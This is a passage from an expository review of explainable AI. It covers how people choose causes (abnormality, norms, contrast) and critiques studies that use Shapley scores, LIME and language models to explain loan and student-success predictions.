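Miller illustrates the model with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, but faulty seals are unusual, so "because of faulty seals" is the better explanation. Hilton later pointed out that the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals only a likely one, so people can't simply be choosing the cause they are surest of.

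Under the contrastive test, if the questioner names no foil, the normal case can serve as one, and the explanation leaves out whatever the two cases share. Hilton gives the example of the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. The war was a necessary condition, but it doesn't explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional weapons, because the countries would have been at war either way.

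### Testing the model

The main rival in 1986 was a model that Harold Kelley had proposed in 1967. Kelley thought that people work like scientists analysing an experiment, looking for something that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Researchers tested this with short sets of facts, such as these:

- Paul helps Linda.
- Almost everyone else who knows Linda helps her.
- Paul also helps most of the other people he knows.
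- Until now, he has rarely done anything for Linda.

According to Hilton, participants given facts in this pattern mostly attributed the help to something about the present occasion, as did Hilton and Slugoski's participants. The abnormal conditions model predicts this answer because Paul's help is unusual only compared with his past behaviour towards Linda. But a model based on what varies with the effect can predict the same answer, so we can't use this result to choose between them.

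*Attribution in conversational context*, a follow-up to the police-report experiment about George's assault, provides better evidence. It found that speakers explained the assault differently depending on what the listener already knew. Whatever varied with the assault was the same for both listeners, so covariation alone can't explain the change. The change makes sense if "abnormal" means abnormal given what the speaker and listener both take for granted. The researchers had also expected people who are good at adjusting their behaviour to an audience to tailor their explanations more, but if anything these people tailored them less.

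Kahneman and Tversky's story of Mr. Jones, whose family wished he had kept to his usual route or departure time, also supports the model. The story shows that abnormality isn't the same as low probability. Miller notes that participants did not simply undo the least probable event. That was presumably the two vehicles reaching the junction in the same second, which doesn't depart from anyone's routine.

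Abnormality is not the only influence on which events people imagine undoing. They apparently give priority to what someone could have controlled. In a scenario from a study by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, a Mr. Bianchi came home late and found his wife unconscious on the floor, and she later died. Four events had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, whether or not it was normal for him.

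### Unusual or against the rules

"Abnormal" can mean statistically unusual or contrary to a rule. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes descriptive norms, which concern what is typical, from prescriptive norms, which include laws, moral standards, institutional policies and the proper functioning of a machine or an organism. A faulty seal would violate a prescriptive norm even if most seals were faulty.

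The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that both kinds of norm influence what people pick out as a cause. The best-known evidence comes from an earlier study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, in which participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them all the time. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Most participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem, and most disagreed that the assistant had. Taking a pen was typical for both, so the rule must explain why participants judged them differently.

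Miller reports a similar result from Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, who described a man delayed by several things he had chosen to do. Participants were more likely to cite an inappropriate choice, such as stopping for a burger, than an acceptable one, such as visiting his parents.

People's expectations of a kind of thing are also norms. Beekeepers paint a mark on almost all domesticated queen bees, so an unmarked queen is unusual, but nobody would think anything was wrong with her. A bee without a stinger is abnormal in a stronger sense, because having a stinger is part of being a bee.

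The applicant's missed payment is abnormal in both ways, because missed payments are rare and she had agreed to pay on time. Being new to the bank is neither rare nor against any rule. If almost everyone missed payments, hers would no longer be unusual, but it would still break a rule. A program that has only the data can measure how common missed payments are, but it can't determine that people are supposed to avoid them.

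Someone therefore has to supply the rules. Zhang and colleagues have a language model read a story and judge whether each event violated a norm and whether someone did it deliberately. A fixed procedure then combines these judgements with a causal analysis. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in another department and is not responsible for oiling it, notices Janet's mistake and does nothing. The accepted answer is that Kate's inaction caused the machine to break down. The program reaches this answer because her inaction was deliberate, so this is another case in which intention matters even though the person broke no rule.

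### When either cause would do

In 2017 Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe reported that when an outcome has two causes, people favour the abnormal one if both were needed and the normal one if either would have been enough. Several other groups have since found the same pattern.

Among people with low incomes, the decision depends on the missed payment (M) and the lack of a previous loan (N). If a lender refused only people with both problems, most people would presumably blame the missed payment. The applicant's lender refuses anyone with either problem, so the same research suggests that people would cite her lack of a previous loan.

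One explanation is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and more readily imagine things being normal. They can easily imagine the applicant without her missed payment. If the bank refuses only applicants with both problems, she gets the loan in this imagined case, so the missed payment seems important. If either problem is enough for a refusal, the bank still refuses her, so the missed payment seems not to matter.

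*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) offers a different but compatible explanation, based on what a listener can do with the answer. In its example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not about how fires start. For all he knows, the fire depended on the roof alone, on the drought alone, on both together, or on either one. Alice knows which of these is true and can mention one cause.

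Alice doesn't know why Bob is asking, so she assumes he might want to control whether similar houses burn. Harding and colleagues model this as a "manipulation game". Bob picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would alter the outcome, across all possible combinations of roof and weather.

Suppose Alice says, "Because the roof was thatched." Bob can rule out that only the drought mattered. If he considers the other three possibilities equally likely, changing the roof has a two-thirds chance of altering the outcome, and changing the drought has a one-third chance, so he picks the roof. He would have picked the drought if she had mentioned that instead, so Alice should mention whichever factor is better to change.

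Suppose thatched roofs are rare and droughts are common. If a fire requires both, replacing a thatched roof prevents a fire whenever there is a drought, which is often, while ending a drought helps only the few houses with thatched roofs. Alice should therefore cite the roof, the abnormal cause. If either alone is enough to cause a fire, replacing the roof helps only when there is no drought, which is rare, so she should cite the drought.

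The same reasoning applies to the loan. If a refusal required both problems, changing M would alter the decision for the 80% of people who are new to the bank, and changing N would alter it for the 10% who have missed a payment. Under the lender's actual rule, the figures are 20% for M and 90% for N, as in the previous section, so the bank should cite N.

Listeners can also draw inferences from which cause a speaker mentions. Harding and colleagues cite work by Lara Kirfel and others showing that people who know which cause is abnormal can infer from an explanation whether the outcome required both causes. If the bank tells the applicant only that she missed a payment, she may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the refusal required both problems and that clearing up the payment would get her the loan. The bank could prevent this mistake by saying "either of these would have been enough."

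The account fits results that psychologists already had, which is weaker support than a successful new prediction. It also measures abnormality by how often something happens, so it doesn't yet explain why people blame the professor for taking a pen even when professors often take pens. A listener who wants to change the outcome for one person also has a different problem from one who wants to change it for people in general. For this applicant, changing only M or only N would not change the outcome.

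### How Shapley scores treat rare features

An attribution method that uses the population as its baseline also takes account of how common each feature is. Suppose, again among people with low incomes, that a lender refuses only those with both M and N. The refusal rate is 0.08 when nothing else is known, 0.80 among people who have missed a payment, 0.10 among people who are new to the bank, and 1 among people with both problems. With two features, each Shapley score is the average of the feature's contribution when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

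φ(M) = 1/2 × (0.80 − 0.08) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81

φ(N) = 1/2 × (0.10 − 0.08) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.11

The missed payment, which is the rarer feature, gets most of the credit, and most people would also judge it that way. Its score is higher because the comparison is with the average person, who is much more likely to be new to the bank than to have missed a payment. Under this rule, the gap between the two scores always equals the difference in how common the features are, which here is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

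If either problem is enough for a refusal, the refusal rate starts at 0.82 and rises to 1 once either feature is known. The feature revealed first gets the whole increase of 0.18, and the other gets nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.09.

| Rule for people with low incomes | Score for M | Score for N | Changing M matters | Changing N matters | Cause people tend to cite |
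|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if both M and N | 0.81 | 0.11 | 80% | 10% | M, the rare one |
| Refuse if either M or N | 0.09 | 0.09 | 20% | 90% | N, the common one |

The two features in the second row get equal scores no matter how rare one is and how common the other is. This is also why M and N tie at 0.06 in the full loan example, where income is a feature too. SHAP therefore reproduces people's preference for abnormal causes when both causes are necessary, but not their preference for normal causes when either one is enough.

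SHAP also favours rare features when features don't interact. If a model added one point of risk for each problem, the missed payment would score 0.9 and the lack of a previous loan 0.2, because the average person has 0.1 of a point from missed payments and 0.8 from lacking a previous loan. Someone who saw those scores might conclude that the model penalises missed payments more heavily, although it adds one point for either problem.

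None of this applies if the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, because the calculation then doesn't depend on how common the features are.

### Mistaking importance for abnormality

Some developers have treated a high importance score as a sign of abnormality. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) presents a system that explains a vision model's classifications of street scenes. The system removes one type of object at a time, such as cars or trees, and records how much the probability of the predicted scene changes. It converts these changes to scores from 0 to 10, which a language model uses to answer questions.

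Tekkesinoglu and Kunze base their system partly on Miller's survey, and they rightly note that people select unusual causes. They say that in machine learning, abnormal events correspond to "deviant or higher feature importance values", so they instruct the language model to highlight "abnormal values" that contribute significantly to the prediction.

In the paper's main example, the vision model assigns a probability of 52% to the image showing a parking lot. Removing the cars reduces this to 17%, so cars score 10, and the explanation cites them as the key indicator. This explanation is sensible, but it has nothing to do with abnormality, since parking lots normally contain cars.

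An importance score measures how much the output changes when a feature is missing, not how unusual the feature is. In the loan example, low income has by far the highest score even though half the population has it, while the missed payment is the rarest feature and ties for the lowest score. Selecting features by rarity alone could also go wrong, because an applicant might have an extremely rare surname that the model ignores. A selection rule based on abnormality should therefore consider only features that contributed to the decision, and then check how unusual each one is.

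The word "deviant" could better describe a feature that matters far more to this prediction than it usually does, such as a fence when the model normally relies little on fences. That could be a surprising fact about the model and worth mentioning. Detecting it would require data on how important fences are across many images, but the table given to the language model covers only the current image.

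The evaluation doesn't expose the problem. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze checked whether the explanations cited the features that scored above 5. GPT-4's explanations fully met this requirement in 32 of 42 scenarios and GPT-3.5's in 10. The results show that GPT-4 was better at picking out the largest numbers in a table, and they would have been the same if the instructions had said "important" instead of "abnormal".

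### Selecting what people find relevant or surprising

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, keep abnormality and importance separate. They start with an ordinary attribution and then ask people which of its features to emphasise. They propose three possible goals for the selection:

- Relevance: show the reasons that the person would consider relevant to the task.
- Abnormality: show the reasons that the person would find surprising.
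- Changeability: show the features that the person could most easily change.

Lai and colleagues apply abnormality to how the model uses a feature, whereas Hilton and Slugoski apply it to the condition itself. A loan applicant may know that she is new to the bank and still be surprised that it counts against her. Lai and colleagues recommend selecting for abnormality when looking for errors in a model, where a developer could say which features the model should not rely on. They also suggest it for analysts looking for unfamiliar patterns. For a refused loan applicant, they recommend selecting for changeability instead.

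The researchers tested only relevance. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a deliberately imperfect classifier, which was right 85% of the time. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each prediction. In the selective version, a small second model predicted which of those words people would consider relevant and greyed out the rest. They chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, to see whether people would notice its errors.

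The first study had 118 participants. People in the selective groups began by giving their own views on ten sample reviews. They later said they understood the classifier better and found it more useful, but that the task was more mentally demanding. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews, and two accounted for a large share of the mistakes.

The second study had 161 participants and based the selection on the views of participants in the first. When each participant saw a random set of reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced agreement with the classifier's wrong predictions from 44.4% to 31.5%. With the original 20 reviews, selective explanations again brought no significant improvement, and results were slightly worse, so the benefit may depend on which reviews people see.

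Relevance and abnormality can conflict as criteria for selecting reasons. When the classifier was wrong, greying out the words that people considered irrelevant increased the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. This would help someone judge a review, but it could hinder someone debugging the classifier. For example, the earlier classifier used the word "Posting" to tell Christian messages from atheist ones. Most people would call that word irrelevant, so selecting by relevance would make it less prominent, even though a developer needs to see it. Partly to preserve this information, Lai and colleagues grey words out instead of deleting them. Their experiments do not establish whether selecting surprising reasons would help developers find errors faster.

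### Unusual compared with what?

Any measure of abnormality needs something to compare the case with. Hart and Honoré gave the example of a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife says the parsnips caused it, because he always has the ulcer and rarely eats parsnips. His doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips without trouble. Both cite something abnormal, but the wife compares him with himself on other days, while the doctor compares him with other people.

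The general population is a convenient comparison group for the loan example, but not the only reasonable one. Among the people this lender refuses, a low income and no previous loan are the norm, but only 12% have missed a payment. A loan officer who handles refusals all day would find only the applicant's missed payment unusual.

A model's training data can also differ from the population. Suppose a lender that refuses only people with both M and N builds its model from the records of existing customers, only 5% of whom were new to the bank (N) when they applied. If an explainer uses those records as the baseline, M scores 0.47 and N scores 0.52, compared with 0.81 and 0.11 when the baseline is the population. N now scores higher because it is rarer than M in these records, although the rule and the applicant are the same. Developers have good reason to care what is rare in the training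 data, because a model is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but an applicant has no reason to know or care what those records contain.

The theory of conversation suggests using what the person asking considers normal. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. This is a good answer unless Bob already knows about the trip, or knows that it rained there all week. A system could leave out what the applicant already knows, if it could find out what that is.

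But a rule against citing known causes would be too strict. Harding and colleagues describe another case, in which Bob is late to meet Charlie and also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before. Bob knows that Charlie is cross about the lateness and wonders whether the birthday matters too. If Alice says only, "Because you were late," she literally tells him nothing new, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, because otherwise she would have mentioned it. The applicant might likewise want confirmation that her missed payment counted against her, even though she remembers missing it.

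### Rare traits and minorities

Selecting causes by how rare they are can single out members of minorities. Suppose a lender refuses recent immigrants who have no guarantor. If 5% of the population are recent immigrants and 90% have no guarantor, the Shapley scores with the population as baseline are 0.90 for being a recent immigrant and 0.05 for having no guarantor. An applicant shown only the top feature would learn that the lender refused her because she is a recent immigrant, but not that a guarantor would have got her the loan.

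Using other recent immigrants as the baseline reverses the result. Her immigrant status then scores 0, and the missing guarantor accounts for the whole difference between her and the others. This explanation is more useful to someone who wants to know what to do next, but it omits that only recent immigrants need a guarantor. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know that above all, and the applicant might too.

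An explanation that cites a rare trait may also seem to imply that something is wrong with having it, because people's causal judgements respond both to what is unusual and to what breaks a rule. The statistics can't prevent this, because they represent both an immigrant and a person who missed a payment as someone with an uncommon value in one column. In this example, the bank should state both conditions and say that it does not require a guarantor from anyone else.

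## A test of the selection theories on student feedback

Most of the methods so far turn one idea about selecting causes into an algorithm. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) wrote several of these ideas as instructions for a language model, had it explain predictions about students, and asked 114 people which explanations they preferred. Participants clearly preferred the language model's explanations to standard ones. But a version without any theory got similar ratings, so the study gives little reason to credit the theories for this preference.

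### Predicting who will pass

The predictions concerned students in three online courses at a European university, on digital signal processing, African cities and geomatics (surveying and mapping). For each course, Swamy and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a student would pass, based on their first five weeks. Of the 45 features describing behaviour each week, 22 concern how students use the videos, 13 their general engagement, 7 whether they keep up with the schedule, and 3 how regularly they study.

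Only 10% of students passed the course on African cities, so a model that always predicted failure would be right 90% of the time. Swamy and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on students who passed and accuracy on students who failed. Balanced accuracy was 91% for signal processing, 80% for African cities and 77% for geomatics.

The explanations drew on LIME, the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) and minimal counterfactual LIME (MC-LIME). *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction* (Cohausz, 2022) introduced MC-LIME. In Cohausz's example, LIME's scores might show that a student's three other courses all make her more likely to drop a fourth, but not how many of them she should give up.

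MC-LIME takes the features that LIME scores as making the bad outcome more likely. It changes them one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, until the prediction flips. For the refused loan applicant, it would stop after changing her income, before reaching her other two problems.

In a test on artificial data, a network predicted that 318 of 1,000 students would drop out, and changing a single feature reversed the prediction for 302 of them. But MC-LIME can only use features that LIME has selected, and in this test LIME did not select two that raised the risk only when they occurred together. In a second test on real students, the features that reversed predictions included age. Cohausz points out that a university could still use this finding to work out why older students struggle, even though students can't change their age.

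### From theories to prompts

Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, all from 2024, to turn this material into feedback. The process has two steps, which follow Miller's distinction between selecting causes and presenting them. In the first, the language model follows instructions based on one theory to write a report from the prediction, the explainer's scores, the student's values for the highest-scoring features, and the syllabus. In the second, it rewrites the report in at most 200 words, in the tone of a comforting professor, and recommends two actions for particular weeks of the course.

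There were eight sets of selection instructions. Participants saw explanations based on these six:

| Prompt | What the language model has to do |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Choose a foil that is abnormal and relevant, then find causes of the fact that are missing from the foil's causal chain |
| Abnormal conditions | Select one explanation that is abnormal, recent and within the student's control |
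| Necessity and robustness | List sets of factors that would explain the output, keep the most necessary, and choose the most robust |
| Pearl's model | Find a minimal set of factors whose change would reverse the prediction |
| Relevance | Select causes that matter to the student and that the student does not already know |
| Step by step | Think step by step |

The other two were a plain contrastive prompt, which gave no guidance on choosing a foil, and one based on statistical relevance.

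In the presentation step, the language model must not mention the prediction, which is odd because the feedback is meant to explain that prediction. Some of the published samples mention it anyway.

### How closely the prompts follow the theories

The contrastive prompt uses Lipton's question, "Why P rather than Q?", but requires causes of P that are "not present in the causal chain of Q". Q never happened, so the language model has to construct a hypothetical causal chain for it. This requirement is closer to David Lewis's condition than to Lipton's.

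There was also little to contrast in the courses, because passing and failing are the only two outcomes, as with getting a loan or not. The prompt still requires the language model to choose a foil, and in one sample the model chose a foil for an input instead of for the predicted outcome. The student was predicted to pass, but the feedback gave as its fact that the student had not passed any problems in week 5, and as its foil that the student could have passed some. This doesn't explain why the network predicted a pass rather than a fail.

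The abnormal-conditions prompt adds recency and control to Hilton and Slugoski's two tests, although Miller's survey discusses these as separate influences. A bigger problem is that the language model lacked the information to identify abnormal values. It received the student's own values, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) across all students and weeks, but no class averages.

The three language models each wrote a report on the same student, who the network was 99.74% confident would pass. The student's number of study sessions in week 5 had a scaled value of 0.09. Gemma called this low compared with the average, but the prompt didn't include the average. GPT-4o called it low compared with the feature's importance, which is on an unrelated scale. Llama said the number of sessions was unusually high.

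The prompt didn't include enough information to tell which of them was right. If the most active student had logged 50 sessions in a week, 0.09 would mean four or five sessions, which might be well above average. A better language model would have the same problem unless the averages were added to the prompt, which would be easy to do. If the number really was low, it was a strange reason to give for a confident prediction of success.

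The necessity-and-robustness prompt defines robustness as the extent to which the output "would still have occurred if conditions were somewhat different". Robustness in this sense means that the outcome persists under changed conditions, rather than that its dependence on a cause persists. The prompt doesn't define necessity. Testing either would require running the network on altered inputs, which the language model could not do.

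LIME's weights don't reliably show which features are necessary, since features with high weights often turn out not to be. MC-LIME provides some evidence of necessity because it returns a change that reverses the prediction. CEM should too, but the prompt presents its output confusingly. It describes CEM as finding the smallest change that would turn a fail into a pass, then lists the results as "feature importances", even for a student the network already predicts will pass. None of the three methods measures robustness.

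In a sample from this prompt, the first "necessary" cause was that the student had not passed any problems in weeks 4 and 5, "which is crucial for mastering the course content". That is a sensible view of how people learn, but it isn't evidence about the network. The prompt based on Pearl's work comes closer to defining necessity, because its minimal set of factors whose change would reverse the prediction is a minimal change set.

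The six prompts also produced much the same content. The appendix gives one sample from each, all for the signal-processing course and apparently for the same student. All six samples cite a lack of problem-solving in or around week 5, and all but the contrastive one add disappointing quiz results that week. The headings differ more than the causes do, with "Abnormal Causes" in one sample, "Necessary Causes" in another and "Relevant Causes" in a third.

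### Grading the explanations

Swamy and colleagues generated 21,915 explanations for 315 students by combining the three explainers, three language models and eight prompts. Three experts then answered yes-or-no questions about a sample of the selection reports, such as whether a report used the network's prediction correctly. GPT-4o answered the same questions, and its answers matched the experts' about 95% of the time. It then graded the rest. For each pairing of explainer and prompt, the average share of yes answers was between 0.82 and 0.99.

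The questions mostly check whether a report uses the right vocabulary. For the abnormal-conditions prompt, one question is whether the text selects causes based on their abnormality. Gemma's and Llama's reports could both get a yes, although they contradict each other. The necessity-and-robustness reports scored 0.96 to 0.99 on the questions specific to their theory, but no one tested whether the causes they cited were necessary.

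GPT-4o also graded its own work. It gave its own selection reports an average of 0.96, Gemma's 0.94 and Llama's 0.88. But it rated Llama's final feedback slightly above its own, so any bias was not consistent. More seriously, the experts checked its grading only on the selection reports, but the study's participants read the final feedback.

The plain contrastive prompt did badly on one question, whether the text kept to the explainer's results. It scored 0.45 with LIME, 0.62 with MC-LIME and 0.65 with CEM, while every other prompt scored at least 0.92. This could be a real weakness of asking for contrasts, because the explainer's scores describe one outcome and a language model asked for the causes of another may invent them.

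However, according to the appendix, the graders judged whether the plain contrastive reports were based "only" on the explainer's results, but whether the others were based "largely" on them, which is an easier standard to meet. The improved contrastive prompt, graded by the easier standard, scored about 0.99. GPT-4o also agreed with the experts less often on the plain contrastive reports (82%) and tended to grade more harshly than they did. The low scores may therefore be due more to the rubric than to the prompt.

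### What participants preferred

Swamy and colleagues recruited 114 students through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The students had to imagine that they were taking the three courses and that the explanations were about their own work. Twice per course, they saw four explanations and picked the one they liked best. Three came from the language model, and the fourth was a base explanation, made directly from the output of LIME, CEM or MC-LIME.

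Participants picked one of the language model's explanations 89.52% of the time, but picking at random would give 75%, because three of the four options came from the model. They picked the base explanation about 10% of the time and each of the other three about 30% of the time on average. If people had compared one language-model explanation with one base explanation, we might expect them to pick the language model's about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is still a clear preference, and with six choices from each participant it is very unlikely to be an accident.

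Vinitra Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), includes the same study. The thesis's conclusion gives the figure as 89.2% and attributes the preference to educators, but no educators took part in this experiment.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several criteria. For usefulness, the contrastive explanations averaged 4.18 and the base explanations 3.59. Swamy and colleagues found no significant differences between the six prompts. In their introduction, they still mention a particular preference for the abnormal-conditions, Pearl and contrastive versions on actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps someone decide what to do, but there is no good reason to rank them without a significant difference.

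The step-by-step prompt is the most informative part of the comparison. Swamy and colleagues call it a baseline but count it with the theory-based versions, so the 89.52% includes votes for explanations that were not shaped by any theory. It shares its prose, tone and layout with the other five. If the theories had made a large difference, its ratings should have been noticeably lower. A small difference could have gone undetected in a study of this size.

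The base explanations, by contrast, differed from the rest in almost every respect. One opened with "This student is predicted to pass the course with likelihood 74.54%", then described how LIME works and listed features under names such as "CompetencyStrength". Its only advice was that improving on these behaviours could help. The language model's versions addressed the reader as "you", mentioned topics from the syllabus, recommended specific work for specific weeks, and came with different graphs. Given these differences, people were very likely to find the language model's versions more actionable.

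Other evidence suggests that people like language models' explanations for reasons unrelated to which causes the explanations select. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) compared a language model's explanations of students' progress with a human teacher's. Participants rated the system's performance much higher with the language model's explanations (by 0.96 standard deviations), but reported understanding the system's purpose about equally well with either. The study suggests that extra length and detail made the language model's explanations more appealing, although it was small and the teacher's feedback was imperfect.

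A better test of the theories would keep the writing style constant. A program could identify which of a student's features are unusual for the class and which would reverse the prediction if changed, and the language model could describe each in the same style. Any difference in people's reactions would then be due to the choice of cause.

### Simulated gains

After choosing an explanation, participants picked one of ten actions for the following week. The most popular were studying more regularly and attempting more problems. Swamy and colleagues used these choices in a simulation to estimate how much the explanations would help, but no student took any of the actions.

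They first trained new networks on six weeks of data. They then took the records of the six students whose predictions had been explained, raised the week 6 features that matched the chosen action by 25 percentiles, and measured how much the predicted performance improved. The average gain was 28.2% for participants who preferred the contrastive version and 24.9% for those who preferred necessity and robustness.

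Predicted gains like these could be entirely unreal. If successful students click on more problems, a network will learn to predict success for anyone who does the same, even if the clicking teaches them nothing. Most of the ten actions involve doing more of something that successful students probably do already, so a randomly chosen action might well produce a predicted gain too. Swamy and colleagues report no figure for random actions or for participants who preferred a base explanation.

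The differences between theories are even harder to interpret. Participants were not assigned to a theory, so the figures for the contrastive and the necessity-and-robustness versions come from different choices about different cases. A student predicted to fail has more room to improve than one predicted to pass, so a version that people happened to prefer for students predicted to fail would look more effective regardless of its content. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that general conclusions would require a larger study.

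The average gain also depended on the explainer: it was 20.7% with MC-LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 13.5% with LIME. Swamy and colleagues suggest that MC-LIME does best because it points to a few features, which suits someone choosing a single action. That is plausible, but the comparison also favours MC-LIME because it selects features that move a network's prediction when changed, and the simulation then measures how far changing features moves the prediction of a very similar network.

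### When the explainer's output is unstable

Every prompt depends on the scores it receives, and these may not be reliable. Swamy's thesis describes earlier work in which five explainers systematically disagreed about the same students and models. It also reports that two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can have very different explanations if their training starts from different random numbers. Most of the variation in CEM's explanations came from the network, but LIME's results also changed a good deal when it was rerun on the same network.

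The thesis used adversarial training to try to reduce this variation. This method trains a network on slightly altered inputs so that it becomes less sensitive to them. For the signal-processing course, it cut the share of features that CEM identified as important from 18% to 5%, and the explanations varied less between networks. These improvements did not appear reliably for other courses, or with LIME and SHAP.

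This means a student could get different reasons for the same prediction from two equally accurate networks, even if the prompt defined necessity perfectly and the language model could test for it. Each reason could be correct about its own network, and the student would have no way to choose between them when deciding what to work on next week.

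## Experiments comparing contrastive explanations and feature attributions

Researchers have tested contrastive explanations by asking people which explanations they prefer, checking whether they can predict the model, measuring the decisions they make with its help, and testing what they can do once the help is gone. Explanations that do well on one of these measures often don't do well on another. The experts who approved CEM's explanations of invoices and the students who preferred a language model's feedback were giving opinions, so neither study shows that anyone understood a model better.

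Few experiments have compared contrastive explanations with attribution scores. More often, experiments have compared contrastive explanations with a text listing every reason for the output, the decision-tree path that led to the prediction, or no explanation. Even if a contrastive explanation does better than a long text, it may not do better than a chart of SHAP scores.

### Counterfactuals or lists of important features?

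One direct comparison comes from marketing research. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) used conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers estimate how much each difference matters. In this study, one option was always a counterfactual explanation, and the other was a ranking of the features that contributed most to the decision. Some rankings also included features that counted against it.

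In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations of targeted ads and of refused loans. For ads, they preferred a ranking of the features that contributed. A typical participant would choose such a ranking over an otherwise similar counterfactual an estimated 77% of the time. For refused loans, participants showed no significant preference for either format.

The second study, with 960 people, covered only loans, and each person saw either refusals or approvals. People who saw approvals strongly preferred rankings. A typical participant would choose a ranking with features on both sides over a counterfactual about 86% of the time for a small loan and 83% for a mortgage. For refusals, there was again no significant difference.

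Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Research in psychology suggests that people would rather think about what happened than about what did not, which counts against counterfactuals. But a counterfactual has an advantage after a refusal, because it describes how to get the loan. An approved applicant has little use for knowing that a lower income would have led to a refusal. Even after refusals, though, counterfactuals only matched rankings.

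People also preferred six-feature explanations to three-feature ones in almost every condition. This is some evidence against the idea that people want only one or two causes, although the study did not test explanations that short.

The main weakness is that participants judged which explanation a fictional person would prefer, and none of them had applied for the loans. The formats differed in presentation as well as content. Ramon and colleagues note that rankings can include numbers and graphics, while counterfactuals often contain a double negative. Some participants may therefore have rejected counterfactuals because of their wording.

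### Surprising predictions

If people ask "why?" mainly when something surprises them, contrast should matter most for unexpected predictions. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions about the features, so a plain explanation lists the answers along the path. The contrastive version added what someone might have expected instead.

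In one example, the tree gave a child priority for a nursery place although the family already had good childcare. The contrastive explanation began with the fact that children with good childcare are much more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%). It then added that such children almost always get priority if their parents' employment situation is challenging and their health is average.

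Of the 83 participants, 41 judged explanations of nursery decisions and 42 judged explanations of whether customers would leave a telecommunications company. They guessed each outcome, saw the prediction, and then compared a contrastive explanation and a plain one side by side. For the nursery, they preferred the contrastive explanation in 55% of judgements and the plain one in 22%. For the telecommunications company, the figures were 46% and 31%. In the remaining cases, they liked both or neither.

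Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Nursery predictions | Contrastive | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's guess | 3.61 | 3.20 |
| Differed from the guess | 3.61 | 2.66 |

The contrastive explanations did equally well whether or not the prediction matched participants' guesses. The gap widened when it didn't match because participants then found the plain explanations less helpful. For the telecommunications company, participants preferred contrastive explanations only when the prediction differed from their guess. However, when nursery predictions matched their guesses, participants thought the contrastive explanations contained more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material.

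Each contrastive explanation included the plain one, so it was about twice as long (60 words on average, against 29). The extra information could account for some of the preference. Maruf and colleagues argue that length can't be the only reason, because some kinds of contrastive explanation were no more popular than the plain version.

In a second experiment, 89 people took the role of patients who had received a prediction about their risk of heart disease. Each had a goal, such as lowering the risk, and chose follow-up questions to ask. When the goal was to understand or change the prediction, the top-ranked question was which changes would produce the other prediction. When the goal was to keep a low risk, it was which changes would leave the prediction the same. Answering that question is close to giving a sufficient set, since the answer identifies features that don't matter as long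 as the others stay fixed. "Why wasn't I given the other prediction?" never ranked higher than third, so these participants were more interested in what they could change than in why they hadn't received the other prediction. But each goal came with a different patient, so details of the patients may have influenced the choices.

Other evidence on surprising outputs is less favourable to contrastive explanations. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (Riveiro and Thill, 2021), 181 participants saw a program's classifications of texts. Factual explanations gave the reasons for an output, while contrastive explanations said why the program chose that output instead of another. Factual explanations suited expected outputs. Neither kind seemed suitable for unexpected outputs, although the contrastive explanations contained some of what people needed.

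In a follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what they would want to know. Most wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations. When it did not, participants who picked from a list disagreed about what they wanted, while those who answered in their own words slightly favoured explanations of how the system worked internally.

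The tasks may explain the difference from Maruf and colleagues' result. Anyone can read a short text and judge which category it belongs to, so an unexpected label looks like a mistake, and people may want to know what went wrong with the program. Participants couldn't check in the same way who should get a nursery place, so they could take a surprising prediction as information about the admissions process.

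### Contrasting with the wrong thing

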